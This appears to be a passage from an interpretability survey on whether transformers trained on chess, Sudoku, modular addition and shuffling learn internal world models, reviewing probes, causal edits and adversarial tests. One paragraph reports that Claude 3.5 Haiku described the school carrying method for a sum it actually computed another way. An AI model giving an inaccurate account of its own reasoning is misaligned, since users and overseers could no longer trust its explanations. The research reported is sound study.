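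The remaining errors were mostly moves through a blocking piece or moves that left the king in check, rather than mistakes about which piece stood where. With 15,000 training games, 168 of the 1,000 predicted moves were impossible for the piece on the starting square, but with 200,000 games only one was. Blocked moves fell only from 48 to 10, and check errors from 40 to 12. For the other movable pieces, 26 blocked moves and 49 check errors remained. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the network may imitate how players in its training games avoid these errors, without learning a general procedure.

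In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The 8-layer model made legal moves 99.6 per cent of the time, and the 16-layer model 99.8 per cent. Karvonen then used linear probes to read the board from the models' activations, classifying each square as empty or by the type and colour of its piece. The probes were right for 99.1 per cent of squares in the smaller model and 99.6 per cent in the larger one, compared with about 75 per cent in untrained copies.

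*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that, as in Othello, the probes worked when they labelled pieces as "mine" or "yours" and failed when they labelled them as white or black. The paper also tested whether easily predicted squares inflated the scores. Excluding empty squares and pieces that had not moved lowered the probe's F1 score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

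To test whether the networks used this board, Karvonen chose the piece that a network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the network's activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Karvonen sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions. Without the edit, only about 41 per cent of the moves were legal on a board without the piece, mainly because the networks kept moving that piece. With the edit, the share rose to 90.4 per cent in the smaller network and 92.0 per cent in the larger one.

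In the larger network, only 85.4 per cent of the moves were legal on the original board. At least 6.6 per cent of all moves were therefore legal only if the piece was gone, such as a queen moving to the vacated square. A network could also score higher by avoiding the deleted piece while still treating its square as occupied, but that would not explain these moves. This is good evidence that the network works out its moves from the board. Comparison with a random edit of the same size would strengthen it, because the deletion also made the probe's reading of other pieces less distinct.

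### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

Karvonen's networks still made about one illegal move in every few hundred. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such failures deliberately. They call a model *sound* if it never produces an invalid continuation after any valid input. In symbols, for every valid sequence s that has a valid continuation,

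m(s) ∈ W(s)

where W(s) is the set of valid continuations and m(s) is the one that the model chooses, here the most probable. A single counterexample disproves soundness. Unlike the compression test of Vafa and colleagues, the definition needs no probability threshold. It also asks for less, since a model would be sound if it could find just one legal move in every position.

Balogh and Jelasity argue that soundness is the most one can hope to learn from examples. A learner that sees only valid sequences will eventually see one that contradicts its idea of the rules if that idea is too narrow, but never if it is too broad. For this reason, as Gold proved in 1967, no method is guaranteed to eventually identify the right language from valid examples alone, even when the candidates are limited to languages that finite automata can describe. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner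 can still come to produce only valid new sequences if it doesn't have to be able to produce all of them.

These are worst-case results about large families of possible languages, and they don't account for how often each example occurs. A learner can infer a lot from frequencies in uniformly random games, because a move that never follows a very common position is almost certainly illegal. The argument is more relevant to games between good players, who almost never choose many of the legal moves.

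Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, four on each of six collections of games. Each model had 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Three collections contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which the chess program Stockfish played white, and 16 million human games from Lichess. For each collection, one model learned to predict the next token as usual, and another learned to spread its probability evenly over all legal squares. The other two each combined one of these methods with training a linear board probe alongside the network.

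On unseen games, the models trained on the three largest collections made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had each model play black against an adversary that always made legal moves. After the moves a₁ to a_k, the adversary chose

a*_(k+1) = argmax over legal a_(k+1) of [ max over illegal a_(k+2) of M(a_(k+2) | a₁ … a_(k+1)) ]

M is the probability that the model gives to a reply. For each of its legal moves, the adversary finds the model's most probable illegal reply. It then plays the move whose illegal reply has the highest probability. Suppose the adversary has two legal moves, and the most probable illegal reply has a probability of 0.02 after the first and 0.30 after the second. The adversary plays the second. The model may still answer with a legal move that has a higher probability than the illegal one, in which case the adversary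 tries again on its next turn.

Each model played 1,000 games, starting from openings in its own training data. The adversary succeeded in 97.2 per cent of games against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, although 99.86 per cent of that model's moves on test games were legal. The next-token model trained on Lichess had almost the same legal-move rate, 99.85 per cent, but the adversary succeeded in only about 39 per cent of games against it.

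The Lichess model did much worse when the games began with random legal moves that were not in its training data:

| Opening | Adversary succeeds | Random legal opponent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| From training games | about 39% | 10.7% |
| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 24.4% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 49.5% |

Balogh and Jelasity think this model seemed robust because its moves kept leading games towards familiar positions. This pattern resembles the results of Vafa and colleagues, whose shortest-path networks failed when detours took them off familiar routes. The pattern is strong evidence against the fourth claim, that the outputs come from a general rule, because the rules of chess don't change after an odd opening.

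### What the success rates count

The adversary succeeded against the random-game model in 97.2 per cent of games. In 44.5 per cent of games, the model made an illegal chess move, and in another 50.2 per cent it predicted that the game was over when it was not. The latter is also a real error, because the random games used to train the model all ended according to the rules.

Predicting the end of an unfinished game is less clearly an error for the Lichess model, because 70 per cent of its training games ended early, usually when a player resigned or both agreed to a draw. Even a perfect predictor of Lichess games would therefore sometimes predict a resignation. Balogh and Jelasity also tested an opponent that always played the legal move to which the model gave the highest probability for white. The Lichess model failed in 28.7 per cent of these games, but it made an illegal move in only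 3.0 per cent and wrongly predicted the end in 21.2 per cent.

Many models also broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract board representation that is independent of length. But these transformers use the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each position in the text, and the vectors for positions beyond the longest training game were never trained. A model could therefore fail there even if it represented the board well. When the team repeated the experiment with the LLaMA design, which encodes position differently, some models could make legal moves beyond that point. The adversary still had a success rate of 65.9 per cent against the Lichess next-token model.

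Training on all legal moves raised a random opponent's success rate on Lichess games from 10.7 to 91.4 per cent, although this method should teach the rules more directly. The length limit probably explains this result. Illegal moves and false endings account for only about 17 of those 91 percentage points, and the games averaged 132 moves after the opening, compared with 50 for the next-token model. A model that imitates human players probably checkmates a random opponent fairly soon, whereas games against a model that gives every legal move the same probability continue to the limit.

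None of the models is sound, since one counterexample is enough to rule that out. But the success rates are a poor measure of how much of the rules a model has failed to learn.

### The case against the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that, in most of their models, the board that a probe reads has no causal role in predicting moves. They support this with three tests.

They first used a second adversary, which chose the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, this should have led to many illegal moves. The attack did make the probe less accurate, but it led the next-token model trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move in only 54.1 per cent of games, compared with 67.3 per cent when the adversary moved at random. Against the Lichess model, it succeeded in about 6 per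 cent.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients at each position. One was the direction in which changing the last layer's activations would most improve the next-token prediction, and the other was the direction that would most improve the probe's reading of the board. The average cosine between them was between 0 and 0.034 in all 24 models, so the two directions were nearly at right angles. From this they conclude that the two tasks use independent parts of the activations.

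Finally, they checked whether each illegal move produced by the attack on the probe would have been legal on the board that the probe read. Their paper defines the resulting ratio in two opposite ways. The caption describes it as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the probe's board, while the main text describes it as the share that are illegal there. The caption must be right, because the ratio is 2.3 per cent for the Lichess next-token model with a jointly trained probe, and that probe reads almost every square correctly on ordinary test games. If the probe's board is almost identical to the true board, a move that is illegal on one will nearly always be illegal on the other, so 2.3 per cent makes sense only as the share of moves that are legal on the probe's board.

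On this reading, most of the illegal moves in 22 of the 24 models were also illegal on the probe's board. For the ordinary Lichess model, about 81 per cent were. The activations often contained the correct information even when the model made an illegal move.

### Why the last layer is the wrong place to look

When a model represents the board correctly but makes an illegal move, it may have used the board but applied the rules badly, for example by overlooking a check. Toshniwal and colleagues found such errors in a network that almost always located its pieces correctly. An illegal move therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the board. Nor can it show how the model produced its legal moves, which were more than 99 per cent of the total in the models trained on the largest collections.

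The other two tests depend on a probe that reads only the last layer. By then the model has already computed its move, and all that remains is to convert the activations into token scores. Write x for the last layer's activation vector, U for the matrix that turns it into token scores and P for the probe's matrix. The two gradients are

g_token = Uᵀ(p − y)  and  g_board = Pᵀ(q − b)

where p and q are the predicted probabilities for the next token and for the squares, y and b are the correct answers, and ᵀ means that the matrix is transposed. The first gradient is a combination of the rows of U, and the second is a combination of the rows of P. Suppose the model computes its moves from the board in layer 6. The last layer could then hold the finished scores along the directions in U and a leftover copy of the board along other directions. The gradients would be at right angles even though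 every move depended on the board.

We should also expect small cosines between unrelated directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.036 (1/√768). In *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues measured about 0.03 for shuffled probe directions in 512 dimensions. The gradient test therefore fails to find a connection at the last layer, but it does not show that there is none anywhere in the model.

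Karvonen's results for edits at a single layer show how misleading the last layer can be. These are the shares of moves that were legal on the edited board in the 8-layer network:

| Edited layer | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

The unedited network scored 41.0 per cent. An edit at layer 5 more than doubled that score, while an edit at the last layer barely changed it. Anyone who tested only the last layer would have concluded that the network doesn't use its internal representation of the board.

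Chawla and colleagues found a similar difference in a network trained on two versions of Othello that had the same rules but different tokens for the squares. They gave it games in one version and rotated its activations to match the other. The network then predicted the corresponding moves in the other version almost perfectly, but only if they rotated the activations before the last layer.

Another weakness of the attack on the probe is that it may have found positions where the probe was wrong but a better copy of the board in the middle layers was still right. Balogh and Jelasity's probes label pieces as white or black, which had worked badly in earlier studies. When they trained the probe separately on the Lichess next-token model, it correctly labelled 97.0 per cent of all squares, but only 91.8 per cent of those that held a piece or that the probe labelled as occupied.

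Training the probe together with the network made the last layer's board nearly perfect, but lowered the adversary's success rate against the Lichess next-token model only from about 39 to 35 per cent. This shows that an accurate board in the activations is not enough for legal play, but a joint probe at a middle layer would better test whether a more accurate board helps, because later layers could then use it.

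The conclusion that the board has no causal role is therefore unsupported. Karvonen's edits show that the board does have a causal role in a similar network, though that network used a different notation and had fewer parameters. Nobody seems to have edited the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's 24 models. Doing so would settle the question for those models.

### Applying the rules and keeping track of the board

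When a model reads only a list of moves, an illegal move can come from a wrong internal representation of the board or from a badly applied rule. Giving the model the board is one way to separate the two. For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on more than 500 million written descriptions of positions, each paired with the best move according to Stockfish. They removed positions that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens.

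All of the model's moves were legal in 2,000 familiar positions. On five sets of unfamiliar positions, including some with extra queens and some with the back-row pieces shuffled, between 96.5 and 99.6 per cent were legal. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2 per cent were legal. Mészáros and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned rules it can apply in new combinations. That seems mostly right, but adding a queen doesn't change the rules, so the model's few errors show that it doesn't apply them equally well in all positions, even when it is given the board.

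In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) tested the other half of the problem, keeping track of the board. They trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to report the complete state after every move, including castling rights and two move counters. The results show how well different architectures can maintain a board, but not whether one emerges from predicting moves, because the networks learned the state from labelled answers.

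Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three *recurrent* networks, which carry forward a summary of fixed size and update it with each move instead of looking back over the whole list. The table gives the percentage of states that each network got completely right, at two of the four sizes they tested:

| Network | Human games, 8 million parameters | Human games, about 40 million | Random games of the same lengths, 8 million | Random games of the same lengths, about 40 million | Full-length random games, about 40 million |
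|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.4 | 99.96 | 39.1 | 97.4 | 72.9 |
| SLiCE | 96.6 | 99.95 | 74.7 | 96.6 | 73.5 |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1 | 99.99 | 81.6 | 99.0 | 81.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1 | 99.96 | 88.4 | 98.7 | 61.2 |

The advantage of recurrence was clearest at the smaller size, where the recurrent networks were far better. At the larger size, all four networks did about equally well on human games, and the transformer was slightly ahead of one recurrent network, SLiCE, on random games of the same lengths. Every move in the random games also appeared in the training data, so the networks failed on new combinations of familiar moves.

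Every network did much worse on full-length random games, which averaged about 328 moves, than on the human games, which averaged 69. Gated DeltaNet scored lowest, mainly because of the counters. It had the whole board right 87.4 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent for the transformer, but both counters right only 65.9 per cent of the time. General-purpose models also have difficulty with long games. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) scored models' descriptions of a position by the legal continuations those descriptions would allow, and found that GPT-4o, since superseded, became less reliable as games got longer.

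Small error rates add up over a game. The larger transformer got 97.4 per cent of individual states right in random games of human length, but it got every state right in only 76.6 per cent of those games. An adversary that needs only one illegal reply could exploit these errors, even if the model applied the rules perfectly to the board it represents.

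## Sudoku and addition: right answers from an unexpected encoding

The networks trained on Othello and chess represent the board square by square, much as a person would describe it, although the probes found this only with the labels "mine" and "yours". A network trained on Sudoku organises its puzzle differently. In Sudoku, the task is to fill a grid of 81 cells with the digits 1 to 9 so that every digit appears exactly once in each row, each column and each of nine three-by-three boxes. Every cell therefore belongs to one row, one column and one box.

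Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each training text lists the clues, then an end marker, then the steps a solving program took to fill the grid. Each clue or placement is one token, which represents a cell and its digit. The program first fills cells that have only one possible digit, then looks for digits that have only one possible place in a group, and guesses when neither rule helps. If a guess fails, it goes back and tries another. On 150,000 new puzzles, the transformer filled 98.4 per cent of cells correctly and solved 97.5 per cent of the grids.

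### What a cell contains and what the rules need

Kniazev and Fijalkow first trained 81 linear probes, one per cell, to read each cell's digit from the activations at the marker. Accuracy peaked at about 80 per cent. From this result alone, one might conclude that the network represents the grid only imprecisely.

They then trained probes to read whether each digit was still a legal candidate for each cell, and these were perfect in layers 4 to 6. They also trained 243 probes for a simpler fact, whether a digit is already present in a given row, column or box. These were also perfect in those layers and stayed perfect through the last layer.

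A four-by-four version of the puzzle, with the digits 1 to 4 and two-by-two boxes, shows how the candidates follow from the group facts. Suppose the clues are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | | 2 | |
| Row 2 | 2 | | 1 | |
| Row 3 | | | 3 | |
| Row 4 | | | | |

To find the candidates for the first cell of row 3, count how many of its groups contain each digit:

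| Digit | In row 3 | In column 1 | In the bottom-left box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A digit is a candidate if its total is 0, so this cell must be a 4. A linear probe only compares a sum with a threshold, so it can also read the candidates from a network that stores the group facts.

Now swap the 1s and 2s in the first two rows. Four cells have new contents, but every row, column and box still contains the same digits as before, and the same cells are empty. Any continuation that is legal on one grid is legal on the other, so the two grids are the same state. A probe for cell contents asks the network to distinguish between them, although the rules of Sudoku never require it. The 80 per cent is therefore poor evidence against an accurate internal state. (The group facts are not quite the whole state,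 because a solver also has to know which cells are empty.)

The perfect scores also call for some caution. Each clue token specifies a cell and a digit, so a linear function of the clue list can already compute which digits are in which groups. Under Li and colleagues' definition, these facts would not count as a learned world model. But the clue list gives the contents of every filled cell just as easily, and the network lost some of that detail while keeping the group facts. This contrast is more informative about the network than the perfect scores alone.

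The probes' directions also fit this account. If each cell's direction for "this digit is a candidate here" were the sum of three perpendicular group directions of equal length, the directions for two cells would have a cosine of 1/3 if the cells shared one group and 2/3 if they shared two. The measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that shared no group.

Another probe failure occurred when Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the group probes to later steps of a solution without retraining them. The share of fully correct readings fell towards zero because most digits become present in most groups as the grid fills up, so a threshold learned on sparse grids no longer works. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, stayed at about 1.0 in layers 4 to 7.

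### From the groups to a placement

To test whether the network uses the group facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 grids in which it was about to place a digit in a cell. They edited only the three directions for the presence of that digit in the cell's row, column and box, setting them to the values they would have right after the placement. At layer 4, the score for the placement fell by about 25 from an average of 16.8, and the network's first choice changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new first choice was legal on the original grid 73 per cent of the time. It was illegal the rest of the time, which suggests that the edit did some damage, and a random edit of the same size would help to show how much.

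Some attention heads in the middle layers specialise in particular groups. They lower the scores of digits already present in those groups and raise the scores of missing digits. Replacing one such head's output with its average raised the scores of illegal placements in the head's own region by 0.94 to 1.69, depending on the head, and slightly lowered them in a comparison region.

Before the MLP in the last layer, the network has ranked the digits for each cell. When a cell has only one candidate, that digit ranks first 98.8 per cent of the time. Ninety-one neurons in the last MLP then help select which cell to fill. Each is active only when one particular cell has exactly one candidate left. Seventy-one cells have one such neuron and ten have two. An active neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount, so the same digit still ranks first.

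Kniazev and Fijalkow tested these neurons on 1,000 grids with two single-candidate cells. For the cell the network was about to fill, they replaced the neurons' activity with its average. The correct digit's score fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose by 0.66. This is good evidence that the neurons affect the network's output in the way their activity suggests.

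The result is an unusually complete account of how the network gets from state to output, but only for the simplest kind of step. It doesn't explain how the network finds a digit with only one possible place, or how it recovers from a wrong guess. The solving program always fills single-candidate cells first, so the neurons may reflect that program's fill order as much as the rules of Sudoku.

### Adding numbers as angles

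A network can add correctly without using the textbook method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a very different method in a one-layer transformer. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, just as the toy counter adds modulo 3. It saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs during training and eventually got nearly all the others right.

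The network turns each number into an angle. For a chosen frequency k, it represents a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/113. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and the remainder takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The network has only the coordinates of the points to work with, so it combines them by multiplication:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

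sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, the number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The first formula gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is where the circle has the number 2. The scores for all seven possible answers, at three frequencies, are:

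| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by 0.38. The right answer scores highest at every frequency, but the closest wrong answers vary, so adding the scores raises the lead to 3.5. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015. The network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

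The evidence for this method is strong because it goes beyond the circles. Nanda and colleagues found directions in the MLP's activations that match the cosines and sines of w(a + b), with 93 to 98 per cent of the variation explained. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy stayed the same. Removing the five frequencies from the scores reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. These results support the fourth claim well, since the network applies one rule to all pairs.

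A probe could easily miss this encoding. If the vectors for the numbers contained only these five frequencies, the best linear probe for a number's size would explain less than 1 per cent of the variation, because neighbouring numbers are far apart on every circle. A researcher who tried only that probe might conclude that the network hardly represents numbers, although it adds them almost perfectly.

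The network first memorised its training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the circular method grew stronger, but performance on new pairs stayed poor. That performance improved suddenly only when the memorised answers began to fade. So for thousands of passes, the network was internally much closer to the rule than one could tell from its outputs.

### Two methods with the same circle

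Finding numbers on a circle doesn't reveal how a network adds them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add modulo 59 and found two methods that both start from circles. They call the method of Nanda and colleagues the Clock. The other method, the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

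The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum modulo 59 have midpoints on one line through the centre. Each possible answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices, and the network has to compute which pair contains the midpoint.

The midpoint has only half the required angle, and it can be on either side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. A network can compute absolute values easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply its two inputs. The final score is roughly

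|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks the Pizza's scores when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. Modulo 7 with k = 1, the pairs (1, 1), (5, 4) and (6, 3) all have the answer 2. The Clock gives that answer a score of 1 for all three pairs, but the Pizza gives it 1.00, 0.90 and 0.22 respectively. The problem is worse on a twelve-hour clock face, because 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

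Using several circles with different frequencies makes up for this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent. A Clock network restricted to three circles got every sum right.

Two tests distinguish the formulas. In the Pizza, a and b matter only through their average, so the same small change to either number's vector should have the same effect on an answer's score. Zhong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two effects and found 0.99 for a Pizza network and 0.33 for a Clock network. The other test measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation across all pairs. A low value means the score depends mainly on the difference, as the Pizza predicts. The value was 0.17 for the Pizza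 network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

The Pizza network gave both numbers fixed, equal attention, while the Clock network had ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention settings between these two and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention became more flexible. Wider networks switched at a higher level of flexibility. All the networks compared had perfect accuracy on the validation set, so checking their answers could not have revealed which method they used.

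Many networks with perfect accuracy used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The circle is therefore one of several possible encodings, even for this simple task.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract method. This method is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. The argument is compatible with the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured, because both methods narrow down the answer by combining several periodic clues but compute each clue differently. Whether they count as one algorithm depends on how detailed the description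 is.

### Heuristics or a helix?

Language models trained on ordinary text also learn to add, and two studies of largely the same models reached apparently opposite conclusions about how they do it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder.

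None of these patterns gives the answer alone, but each slightly raises the right answer's score. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into such types, then switched off one type at a time. On problems that fit that type's pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent. It fell less on other problems. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

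The experiment shows that the neurons matter, but the criterion for classifying them was loose. A neuron was assigned to a heuristic if the match between its activity and the heuristic's pattern exceeded 0.6. The researchers also chose the patterns themselves, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. Neurons that seem to follow unrelated rules could still be parts of a single calculation.

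Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such a calculation in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a generalised helix:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first coordinate grows with the number, and each remaining pair goes around a circle once every time the number increases by T. For example, the circle with T = 10 captures the last digit, and the one with T = 2 captures whether the number is even.

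To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for *a* with this nine-coordinate approximation. The approximation raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activations and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the same size. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix therefore describes well what the model uses when it adds. It is a weaker description when the model multiplies by 1.5, where the general-purpose summary recovers more of the full activations' effect.

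In their account, attention copies the helices for a and b to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. They call this the Clock algorithm but say they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The evidence supports a helix for each number and one for the sum, but how the model gets from one to the other is still a guess. This matters because the small networks of Zhong and colleagues can start with the same circles and use either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

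Periodic number vectors can appear in models that make little use of them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong signals at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained language model they examined, and in simple counts of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10, but a linear probe for a number's last digit did no better than chance on it. The same kind of probe scored 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The LSTM's number vectors varied so much in other ways that the groups for different last digits overlapped.

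Fu and colleagues include the modular addition work of Nanda and colleagues among studies that inferred too much from periodic signals. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Nanda and colleagues, who also tested the method by replacing neurons and removing frequencies. It applies more clearly to studies that only inspect how the numbers are arranged.

### How the two accounts fit together

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) largely reconcile the two accounts, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP, that are essential for adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer's MLP instead left accuracy at 86 per cent.

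Individually, the neurons resemble heuristics. One is active when an even number plus an odd number gives an odd sum, and another when two even numbers give an even sum. But the neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each cluster writes to the circle with the same period. The contributions within a cluster add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on that circle. For 18 + 4, the arrows point to 0 on the circle of 2 and to 2 on the circles of 5, 10 and 20, all of which fit 22. Narrow rules can therefore together carry out a calculation that no single neuron performs, much as local checks could add up to a general rule in Othello.

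The same neurons also handle questions about the calendar and the clock. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. The model then tended to answer "14", and never answered with the name of a month. The model's vectors for the twelve months form a circle that is easy to find, but the model doesn't get its answer by moving half a turn around it.

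Sometimes the copied activations produced 114 instead of 14. This makes sense if the sum is stored mainly on these circles, where 14 and 114 have the same positions because they differ by 100, a multiple of all six periods.

The copying experiment also showed that Llama-3.1-8B often does the addition correctly but fails to turn the sum into a month. The model often gets questions wrong such as which month comes twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activations from the questions it got wrong into an addition problem, the model produced the correct sum (30 in the October example) in 63 per cent of trials. They did not work out how the model converts sums into months, and their results cover only one model.

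### A mistaken account of a correct sum

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds by combining partial results. Researchers at the company traced how it computes 36 + 59. One path estimates the sum at around 92. Another works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and any estimate less than 5 away from 95 would give the same answer.

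When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The explanation is right that 6 and 9 determine the last digit, but the traced computation has no step that carries a 1 to the tens column. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but developed its method of adding separately during training. The model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

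The model also uses the memorised table outside problems written as sums. The feature for 6 + 9 is active when the model predicts the year in a journal citation, which requires adding the volume number to a year near the journal's founding. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, consistent with 9 + 9 ending in 8.

Mistakes on longer sums may also help to distinguish the school method from others. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 and found that all of them did badly as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model misaligns the two numbers' digits. In the other, it carries when two digits add up to 9, or fails to carry when they add up to 10.

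For someone using the school method, 9 is as easy to tell from 10 as 3 is from 14, but a method that estimates sizes would have the most trouble at the boundary between 9 and 10. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) probes models for something like this estimate, a continuous "carry potential" that builds up from the other digits, and attributes most wrong digits to wrong internal carries. Borderline errors are consistent with such an estimate, but error counts alone can't establish that models use one. Tests limited to short sums would have shown almost no errors.

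## Permutations, small programs and hidden Markov processes: following a state that is never shown

Some tasks give the network a starting point and a long list of changes, rather than two numbers to add, and it has to work out the current state. In the simplest case, shuffling, the network reads moves such as "swap the last two objects" and has to predict the final order of the objects.

Barrington proved in the 1980s that any method for tracking five or more objects through a series of shuffles can also simulate any finite automaton or evaluate any true-or-false expression, by translating the problem into a list of moves. This result is about how hard the problems are, and does not imply that a network that plays chess translates the game into shuffles.

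Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to track the order of three or five objects. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, and 900,000 lists of 100 moves. The model had to give the objects' order after every move, so a model that answers correctly must have that order in its last layer. This doesn't explain how the model gets through 100 moves with only 12 layers.

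### One shuffle, four methods

Start with three objects in the order ABC and allow two kinds of move. R takes the last object to the front, and S swaps the last two. Going through the list R, S, R, R one move at a time gives

ABC → CAB → CBA → ACB → BAC

Each order depends on the one before, so a transformer that worked this way would need about one layer per move.

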